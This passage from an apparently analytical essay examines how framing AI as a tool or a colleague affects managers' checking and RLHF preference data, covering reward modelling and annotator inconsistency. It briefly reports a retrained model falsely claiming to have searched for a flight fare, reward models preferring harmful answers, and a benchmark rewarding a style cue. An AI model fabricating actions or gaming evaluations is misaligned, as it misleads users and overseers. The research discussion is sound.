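Some of the managers the researchers interviewed already talked this way. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's organisation had an agent called Kevin, and people there responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made a mistake. Another manager said of an AI's errors that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". These managers assign responsibility to something that cannot bear consequences such as losing a bonus. The researchers call this an accountability wedge.

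The explanation fits the subgroup's answers but does not easily account for how managers treated Alex, the human employee. If a subordinate's errors feel like someone else's, managers should have checked Alex's drafts less carefully too, and they did not. Across all organisations, managers kept 56% of the responsibility for Alex's drafts and gave their team 35%, compared with 59% and 21% for the tool's drafts. Sharing responsibility with a human subordinate evidently did not stop them from checking, so the explanation needs something specific to AI employees. HRD suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee, but they could assume the same about a new hire.

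Another difficulty is that weak checking may have caused the shift in responsibility. Managers divided up the responsibility after reviewing the documents, so someone who had skimmed them might have blamed the AI to excuse a poor check.

Results by company size also suggest that the AI-employee label can raise the AI's share of responsibility without lowering F1 scores. In companies with 1,000 or fewer employees, the label raised that share by 5.5 points, one of the more reliable estimates in the manuscript, and F1 scores did not fall.

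It is also unclear what managers meant when they held "the AI system" responsible. Those in the tool group assigned it 14% of the responsibility, but the list had no separate entry for the company that made it. Some of them may have been blaming the company, as Shneiderman was prepared to do for his blurred photographs.

The researchers advise giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work and setting minimum standards for review. This advice follows from their explanation, but they did not test whether naming an owner would restore careful checking.

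### Passing the buck or asking for help

Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG co-authors, told Rogelberg that people making the extra requests for review were "passing the buck". According to Heil, the later draft calls this a "hot potato" effect and points out that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

A more favorable interpretation is that managers had more reason to want a second reader for the AI employee's drafts, because in the subgroup they caught about 30% of the errors in those drafts, compared with 37% in the tool's. The researchers also counted a decision as suitable if the manager asked for help after catching few errors or declined it after catching most of them. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the AI-employee label raised the share of suitable decisions by about 17 percentage points.

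This does not prove that the managers knew they had done badly. Since most people missed most of the errors, anyone who asks for help more often will more often be right to ask, even by guessing. On a related measure, the "employee" label did not improve the match between managers' requests for help and their own estimates of how they had done.

The experiment ended before any second reviewer looked at the documents. The organisation may lose only time if that reviewer is careful, but the errors will stay in if the reviewer also assumes that someone else has checked.

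### People who like AI correct it less

Most of these managers were enthusiastic about AI whichever label they read; about 90% of the tool group were excited about what it could do for productivity. Such enthusiasm may itself weaken checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to extract carbon dioxide emissions figures from tables in company reports. For each of ten cases, participants saw an answer that appeared to come from an AI and had to decide whether to accept it.

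Participants could make a mistake by accepting a bad suggestion, which the researchers call undercorrection, or by changing a good one, called overcorrection. By the measures used in the managers' experiment, undercorrection lowers recall and overcorrection lowers precision.

A week before the task, participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Participants sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the AI's suggestions.

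Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes but could not assign them to participants, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason, such as being more careful. They also did not describe the AI as a tool or a colleague, so the study did not test framing.

Wiles and colleagues found that managers with AI agents on the chart had lower F1 scores than other managers even when they thought they were checking a tool's work (0.44 against 0.49). Enthusiasm for AI might explain that gap, since these managers were also more likely to say that AI helped them do their job better (86% against 77%). It is a poor explanation for the further drop under the AI-employee label, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

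Beck and colleagues varied how much work a correction took. When participants who flagged an error also had to supply the right answer, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Similarly, if a chat assistant asked for a reason after every thumbs-down, some users might stop pressing the button.

When an annotator misses an error in an AI's suggestion, the error also affects models trained on the data. The wrong suggestion looks the same as a right one in the finished dataset, so a model learns it as the correct answer.

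## Choosing between two responses in preference data

When an annotator picks the better of two responses, the developer records the prompt, both responses, the choice, and sometimes the strength of the preference. The record doesn't show whether the annotator saw the assistant as a tool or as someone to talk to. Framing could still influence the choice through the annotator's own view of the assistant, the instructions, or how much the responses sound like a person.

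Suppose two summaries of the same lease both include the fee for leaving early. One opens with "I'd be happy to help! Leases can be so confusing", and the other starts with the rent. An annotator who picks the second may dislike software that talks like a friend, or may just have wanted to see the rent sooner.

### Who writes the prompt and who judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant whose annotators held the conversations themselves. The annotator wrote a message, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. These annotators were also users, so any framing they adopted while chatting could carry over into their choices.

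OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, scored each response to a customer's request from 1 to 7, then ranked all the responses to that request (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. An annotator who didn't write the request has to imagine what the customer wanted, and the annotation instructions can suggest what kind of helper to imagine.

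### The roles that guidelines describe

In the instructions for its final evaluations, OpenAI asked annotators to decide borderline cases by which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". The labelling form also had a box for responses that would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Both describe the role of a helpful employee, although the rest of the instructions mostly use "outputs" and "tasks", terms one might use for a tool.

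Anthropic's instructions to annotators went further towards interlocutor framing. They said the assistant should help as "a friend or subject-expert" would, and should always be polite and friendly. It could show empathy about a personal problem but should answer a practical question concisely. But it could not pretend to be human. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the assistant mentions advice from its son Cody, who lives on the family farm. The instructions call this reply misleading and dishonest.

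The same instructions describe the assistant as a learner. They tell annotators to choose a button near the middle when both replies have serious problems, to avoid "teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior", and never to "reward" it for inventing facts. This wording may affect choices, since Treiman and colleagues found that people respond differently when they know they are training an AI. A separate group of Anthropic's annotators, working under the heading "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair.

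Some later instructions ask annotators to imagine less of a character. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, adapted part of OpenAI's text but asked annotators which response they would prefer to get "from the chatbot". In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers earned one cent for comparing "two AI-generated answers" on helpfulness and appropriate length. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators of code checked whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. Mercor, a data vendor, defines helpfulness in its undated sample *Example RLHF guidelines* as following the annotator's instructions and helping with the task. These documents served different projects, so they don't establish that the industry has moved from presenting assistants as friends to presenting them as tools.

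They also do not show that annotators adopted the suggested role. Bai and colleagues largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of choices, when guessing would give 50%. Annotators also often preferred replies with broken web links, although the detailed instructions warned them to be very suspicious of any link.

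A role can also leave the annotator's job unclear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who apply the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority of their own. An annotator can't work out which of these to be by imagining a customer assistant.

### Measuring how human a response sounds

If instructions say little about what annotators actually had in mind, the responses they chose may say more. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured whether people prefer responses with a more human-like tone. Their score compares how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said":

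score = log { [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] / P("It said" + text) }

P is the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns to the whole phrase. If the "he" and "she" versions together are 1.5 times as probable as the "it" version, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If they are half as probable, the score is about −0.69. A string of computer code gets a negative score, while "Hello!" gets a positive one because GPT-2 learned from text in which people say hello much more often than things do.

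The researchers used only the first 300 characters of each text, roughly 50 words, and averaged 100 calculations per text. An assistant is most likely to put a greeting or an offer of help in this opening, so a response with a chatty opening and a dry explanation could score as more human-like than a reader would judge the whole response to be.

To check the measure, four students each labelled 600 texts, judging 120 of them on whether they seemed to come from a human-like source. The students agreed well on this, and the texts they called human-like scored higher on average. However, the students worked on closely related research and knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human.

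The score reflects a personal, conversational style more than human authorship. A judge's written opinion, for example, would probably score low even though a human wrote it. Texts with high scores contained more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. Among model responses, the score correlated at 0.87 with a similar measure of social closeness, which tests how well a text fits after phrases such as "my friend said".

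### Choices in five datasets

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky compared chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts in five datasets. In all five, the chosen responses had a less human-like tone on average, and the differences were statistically significant.

| Dataset | Responses compared | Who chose | Tone of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Replies from over 20 language models | About 1,500 people in 75 countries | About 4% less human-like |
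| LMSys Chatbot Arena | Replies from over 20 language models | Users at about 14,000 internet addresses | Less human-like, by a smaller margin than in PRISM |
| HH-RLHF | Replies from Anthropic's models | Anthropic's annotators | The same |
| UltraFeedback | Replies from language models | A language model | The same |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Replies written by people on Reddit | Reddit users, by voting | The same |

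Only the first three datasets record people choosing between AI responses. UltraFeedback's labels are "AI feedback", meaning that a language model supplied them. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the Stanford data as Reddit posts with pairs of human-written replies. If Reddit voters preferred a plainer tone, that cannot reflect how they see an AI assistant, because they were not rating one.

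The 4% for PRISM comes from average scores of 0.08 for rejected responses and 0.04 for chosen ones. (One sentence in the paper reverses these averages, which would contradict its conclusion.) Undoing the logarithms gives ratios of about 1.08 and 1.04, so the rejected responses were about 4% higher on this scale. This is a small average difference in wording and doesn't mean that 4% more people preferred the plainer response. With hundreds of thousands of responses, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

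Preferences also varied somewhat by topic. For greetings in PRISM, the chosen responses were about 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, though this difference could be due to chance. People may like "Hi! How can I help you?" in reply to a greeting but find it annoying in reply to a question about tax. In the Chatbot Arena data, chosen responses were less human-like than rejected ones in all ten topics, although the difference for mathematics was not reliable. Preferences in PRISM did not differ reliably by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

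### Tone, length and quality

These results show which responses people chose, but not whether they saw the assistant as a tool or a colleague. Many people prefer brisk replies from human colleagues, so someone who treats the assistant as a colleague can prefer them too. People who treat it as a tool can still enjoy a friendly reply.

Pleasantries also take up space that could have held information. In one pair from the Chatbot Arena, a user asked how to make some code asynchronous. One model replied, "No problem, I can help you with that!" The other began listing ways to do it, and won. The losing response sounded more human, but it didn't answer the question. In another pair, the rejected response claimed to be 30 years old, while the chosen one identified itself as an AI. A user could object to the false claim whether they saw the assistant as a tool or as an interlocutor.

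The five datasets pair responses written by different models or people, so the responses in a pair differ in many ways at once. A better comparison would change only the tone and keep the information and length the same.

### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky came closer to isolating tone by retraining a model. From PRISM, UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena, they selected 500 pairs in which the chosen response was also the less human-like one. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. They trained a control version on 500 pairs selected without regard to tone.

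The model trained for a plainer tone scored lower on human-likeness than both the original and the control. The control also scored lower than the original, which suggests that ordinary training on these preferences can unintentionally make an assistant less chatty.

The researchers then asked US participants to compare the plainer model with the original on 500 prompts where the two models' responses clearly differed in tone. They recruited 492 people across a pilot and the full study, and each judged five pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The plainer response won 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was largest for prompts from PRISM (44% against 35%) and almost disappeared for those from UltraFeedback (38% against 37%).

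This result suggests that developers can make a model sound less human without users clearly objecting, but it doesn't establish that people prefer the change. When a model was simply instructed to sound less human, participants disliked the results, which often seemed "robotic".

The plainer model's overall score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The control scored 0.68. But some parts of the test showed large losses. On one set of easy chat questions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12 for the plainer model and to 0.22 for the control. On harmless questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, the plainer model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.49, while the control's stayed at 0.74. Some gains may reflect style. In one mathematics test, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones,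 so a model can score higher by favouring answers without "I", even if it hasn't got better at mathematics.

Some participants' comments suggest how they saw the assistant. One preferred the plainer response because the other implied that the AI was sorry, "since they do not feel things". Another chose the original because it was "more human and friendly". Others mentioned only that a response was less wordy or more to the point. The preference data would not show whether someone chose a response because it was shorter or because they objected to an apology from a machine.

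A plainer tone does not make a response more honest, either. The retrained model answered a request for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna with a price and a claim to have searched, although a language model on its own cannot search for flights. The participant the researchers quote preferred this answer because it was less wordy. Anthropic's instructions had used a similar invented fare as an example of a terrible response.

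### Measuring framing and preference together

To find out whether framing affects these choices, researchers need to measure framing and choices in the same people. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) did something similar with speakers of African American English and queer slang. Participants answered difficult questions about two short videos with suggestions from two simulated agents, one using standard American English and the other using the participant's own dialect or slang. They then chose the agent they preferred.

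Among those who recognised the intended style, about 70% of the 399 African American English speakers chose the standard-English agent. The 406 speakers of queer slang split almost evenly. Some participants' reasons concerned framing, such as "When using AI, I do not need it to sound like a human being." Others thought the agent was mocking their community, which is a reason to reject it whether they saw it as a tool or a companion.

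Before the task, participants completed a questionnaire on how readily they attribute human qualities to animals, machines and other non-human things. Their scores correlated weakly (at most 0.20) with some of their impressions of the agents, such as how socially present an agent felt, and hardly at all with how often they accepted the agents' suggestions. Basoah and colleagues do not report whether the scores predicted which agent people chose, the comparison that matters most here. A general habit of seeing human qualities in things also differs from treating a particular assistant as someone who understands.

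The purpose of a conversation may matter more than this habit. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky note that people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support, whereas their datasets mostly cover general-purpose assistants. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users ranked their chatbot much closer to a friend than to a tool, so they might reject the brisk responses that won in the Chatbot Arena. But if they did, the reason could be what they wanted from the conversation as much as how they saw the chatbot.

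### Steering annotators' choices

Developers can influence which response people choose without changing the responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle could take across a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50 and ended the game. Participants learned these values by playing the game before they compared any paths.

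A person can judge a path by its partial return, which is the points it collects, or by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible play. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path heads straight towards it for three moves and scores −3. The other goes three moves in the wrong direction but picks up two coins, so it scores −1.

The second path collects more points, but it ends 13 moves from the goal, so the vehicle can finish with at most −1 − 13 + 50 = 36. The first path ends seven moves from the goal, so the vehicle can finish with −3 − 7 + 50 = 40. The second path has a regret of 4 and the first has none. If annotators choose the first path because it shows better decisions, an algorithm that models them as counting points will produce a wrong estimate of what they value.

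The researchers tried to make participants' choices fit one standard or the other.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Effect when the target was points collected | Effect when the target was good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Choices moved towards it (p < 0.01) | Choices moved towards it (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to use the standard | 10 | Choices moved towards it (p < 0.01) | Choices moved towards it (p < 0.01) |
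| Taught the standard in one game, then tested it in another | 10 | Choices moved towards it (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift towards it (p < 0.05) | Smaller shift, possibly due to chance |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Participants' choices were already closer to the good-decisions standard under the neutral question, so there was less room to move them towards it. The statistical tests compared individual choices, about 50 from each person. With only nine or ten people in most groups, one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

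Wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the vehicle ended up. People's choices did not reliably shift towards judging where it ended up, but they did shift towards judging the quality of the decisions.

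The algorithm was usually more likely to find a near-optimal way to play when it learned from choices that researchers had steered towards the standard it assumed. In one exception, it learned less well from people who had been taught to count points than from people left alone, even though the taught group's choices fitted the standard better.

### Whether steering manufactures the preference

One objection to steering annotators' choices is that the developer ends up collecting its own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they changed how people expressed their values in a choice without changing the values. This reasonably describes the game, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin, a move and the goal were worth. They could then check whether the algorithm recovered those values.

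A developer has no such list of values for a chat assistant. If annotators choose warmer lease summaries when asked what they would want from a friend, and drier ones when asked what they would want from software, both sets of choices may reflect their true preferences. By choosing the question, the developer then helps decide how warm the assistant should be. Steering annotators is easier to defend when it directs their attention to something they would agree matters, such as whether a quoted fare is real.

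The game can't show how large such an effect would be. Chat models are mostly trained on comparisons of single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they studied make little difference in such comparisons. A company that labels preference data could measure the effect of the imagined role directly by giving two halves of its annotators the same pairs of responses, but asking one half the customer-assistant question and the other half a question about a piece of software.

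### When the same person gives different answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference before they are asked, contrary to what the objection to steering assumes. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions despite having no opinion, or formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people scored responses, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm,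 then rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to mistakes in doing the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. These labels depend partly on the researchers' judgment of the content. For example, they labeled a changed score for a greeting as no preference because they thought a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

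Removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's summary describes this difference as the shift that filtering produces, but if the halves gave similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

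Filtering may not make the verdicts more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen for it in advance.

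Choices between two responses may be more stable than the scores in these datasets. The participant who scored one greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have used the scale differently each time, and might still have picked the same greeting from a pair every time. But an annotator who is forced to choose between two equally good greetings has to pick one, and a developer who keeps only the winner cannot tell that the annotator had no preference.

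Consistency checks also miss disagreements about what a question means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Framing could produce this difference if people who see the assistant as someone to talk to expect support, and people who see it as a tool expect facts. Both annotators could apply their own meaning consistently and pass every check. Filtering by agreement, however, can remove the less common meaning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgments of each pair and kept the three that agreed most, so if four annotators wanted facts and one wanted support, the final data would leave out the fifth annotator's judgment.

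## What a reward model learns when framing is not recorded

Even a developer who keeps every annotator's judgment usually has to turn them all into one score for each response. Reward models commonly do this with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a person chooses response A over response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the formula uses only the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance of choosing each response is 50%. The predicted chance of choosing the higher-reward response is 73% if the difference is 1, and 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

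The formula suits one person, or many people who want the same thing. If framing changes what people want and the data does not record the framing, training fits one set of rewards to a mixture of preferences.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose 70% of users treat the assistant as a tool and mildly prefer a terse lease summary (A) to a warm one (B). The other 30% treat it as a partner and strongly prefer B. These numbers are invented, and no study has shown that framing divides users this way.

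| Group | Share of users | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool users | 70% | +1 | 73% |
| Partner users | 30% | −3 | 5% |

A wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53% of comparisons, and a single reward model fits this with a reward difference of 0.10 in A's favour. But the average difference across users is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, which favours B. The smaller group's strong preference counts for too little because each comparison records only a win or a loss. These users already choose B 95% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the data.

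The next stage of training can magnify the error. RLHF usually penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour, and training with this penalty multiplies the original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(reward difference / penalty strength). If the original model gives each summary half the time and the penalty strength is 0.1, the learned difference of 0.10 makes the trained model give A 74% of the time, compared with 12% if the reward model had learned the true average of −0.2.

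The result also depends on how often each group gives feedback. If partner users give feedback twice as often as tool users, they supply 46% of the comparisons, and A's share falls to 42%. The reward model now favours B, as the average does, but only because the data overcounts partner users. If the average favoured the tool users' choice, the same overcounting could make the reward model favour the wrong one.

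The average assumes that one person's +1 and another's −3 are on the same scale. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 3 means only that someone chooses very consistently. A partner user may always pick the warm summary because warmth matters a great deal to her, or because she slightly prefers it and can easily spot the difference. A developer who doubts that utilities can be compared across people might instead count how many users prefer each option, in which case A wins with 70% support.

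### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. An unrecorded framing fits this definition. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

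They proved that a reward model trained on enough data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of A = the average of P(A over X) across all responses X

P(A over X) is now the share of the whole population that would choose A over X. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear in the data and that the reward model can give any score to any response.

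This ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average utility, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response independently. Framing probably doesn't work like this, because it would raise the value of many warm responses together for one group of people.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows how the two rankings can differ when three groups of equal size want summaries of different lengths.

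| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary ranks first, although it has the lowest average value and nobody likes it much. In another example, two groups disagree about which of two responses is better, and a third response appears only rarely. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. The mix of warm and terse responses a developer samples could therefore affect which tone ranks higher.

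A better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem using anonymous choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any such algorithm would rank average utilities wrongly for some population. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how bad the loss could get by dividing the best average utility that any model could provide by the average utility that training delivers, with each user's utilities running from 0 to 1.

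The worst-case ratio depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio better than about β/2, or 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. For standard RLHF, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour.

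These are worst cases. In the lease example, if each group's less favoured summary is worth 0, A is worth 0.7 on average and B is worth 0.9, so the ratio is about 1.3.

### Scores that show disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, a response has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that A beats B is

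P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. If a warm response keeps losing to plainly worse ones about a third of the time, a high mean cannot explain the losses, but a large spread can.

One test of the method used Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The model was not given the instruction that applied to each pair. When it was trained on the helpfulness data alone, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in its scores, and on the harmlessness data alone they explained 77%. On the combined data, this fell to 53%, a sign that something outside the text was influencing the choices.

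The researchers then used prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 20% in the version that used a mean and spread, and to 13% in the version that allowed other shapes of distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68% to 66%.

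Applied to framing, the method might reveal that people disagree about warm responses, but a developer would still have to find out why. Scoring by the bottom of the range also makes more sense for harm than for tone. In the three-summaries example, it would again choose the medium summary, which is worth at least 1 to everyone.

### Knowing which choices came from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can do better by recording two choices from each annotator, even without knowing anything else about them. The lease example suggests why. If all users had the same weak preference for A, an annotator judging two similar pairs independently would make the same choice both times in about 50% of cases. In the mixed population, the figure is about 70%, because partner users nearly always choose B. The overall share choosing A is 53% either way, so a developer can detect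 the two groups only from the repeated choices.

Shirali and colleagues proved a limit on training a language model directly on choices, without a reward model. Even with a judgment from every type of user on every pair, a method guaranteed to find the best average policy can learn only from pairs on which all types agree. To use the other pairs, a developer needs separate reward models, which require more training and storage.

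*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, a method from Bose and colleagues that learns a few basic reward functions shared by all annotators and a set of weights for each annotator. If one function happened to score warmth and another brevity, partner users would put more weight on the first and tool users on the second. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new annotator's weights, but the training data must identify who made each choice.

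An annotator's identity is a poor substitute for their framing if the framing changes. Someone who uses an assistant as a tool at work and as a companion in the evening would get a single set of weights, somewhere between those that suit each use. Separate rewards can also be the wrong remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalisation suits people who value different things, whereas people who interpret "helpful" differently need a clearer question. Even with accurate rewards for both groups, a developer who offers a single assistant still has to decide how much weight to give each reward.

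### Literal and pedagogic choices

The users in the examples so far chose what they liked, but someone who sees the assistant as a learner might instead choose whatever teaches it best. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot misjudges which of these a person is doing. A *literal* person does what is best for the task, and a *pedagogic* person acts so that a robot watching them will learn the goal. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching.

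In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two rules and then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that it is forbidden, because its model assumes a teacher would have used the grass if she could. The table shows the average squared error of the robot's probability in each pairing, where 0 is perfect.

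| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.00 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings can never fall in a different order, apart from ties, in any common-payoff game, meaning one in which the person and the robot receive the same score. Write U(person, robot) for that score. The proof has three steps:

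1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does, since helping that robot learn is the purpose of teaching. So U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

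Mistaking a teacher for a literal person is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. This supports assuming that people are literal if the designer wants to limit the worst outcome. If the designer wants the lowest average error, the better assumption also depends on how many people teach, which the designer doesn't control. On the lawn, assuming that people teach reduces the error by 0.056 when they do and raises it by 0.083 when they don't, so it lowers the average error if more than 60% of people are teaching.

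### When people do not teach as the model expects

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score.

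A simulated robot then guessed the rules from each person's moves. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With the teachers, the literal robot was at least as accurate as the pedagogic one, even though the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage. The difference between the two was not statistically reliable.

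One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the model expected. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation.

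A model that allowed for both kinds of behaviour predicted people's moves much better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the rules. Milli and Dragan use a small dataset to illustrate how this can happen, and their example translates easily to corrections. Suppose three users want a shorter answer and six want a warmer one. One of the three and two of the six type only "no", while the others make clear what they want.

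In an accurate model of these users, a third of each group types "no". If the model also treats the two wishes as equally common, a bare "no" is equally likely to mean either one. A second model uses the same equal split but wrongly predicts that two thirds of the users who want warmth type "no". It predicts behaviour less well, yet it gives two-to-one odds that a bare "no" means "warmer", which is the correct proportion, because its error about behaviour happens to cancel its error about how common the wishes are. A developer who tests models of users only on how well they predict feedback could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring what users want.

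Sumers and colleagues offer their mushroom listener, which inferred a guide's horizon and values together, as a response to this risk. The same approach could treat framing as the unknown:

P(values | feedback) ∝ P(values) × Σ P(feedback | values, framing) × P(framing)

The listener sums over the possible framings, so it does not have to commit to one. In the mushroom data, this kind of listener did slightly better than even one that was given the true horizon, because participants did not follow the theory exactly. Every listener that did not take messages literally beat the literal one, contrary to Milli and Dragan's finding. But all of Sumers and colleagues' participants were trying to help a listener, so the study has no data from people who were not teaching.

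A bare choice between two summaries is much weaker evidence of framing than a guide's wording was of the horizon, so the method seems better suited to written corrections than to preference data.

### Modelling what annotators believe about the AI

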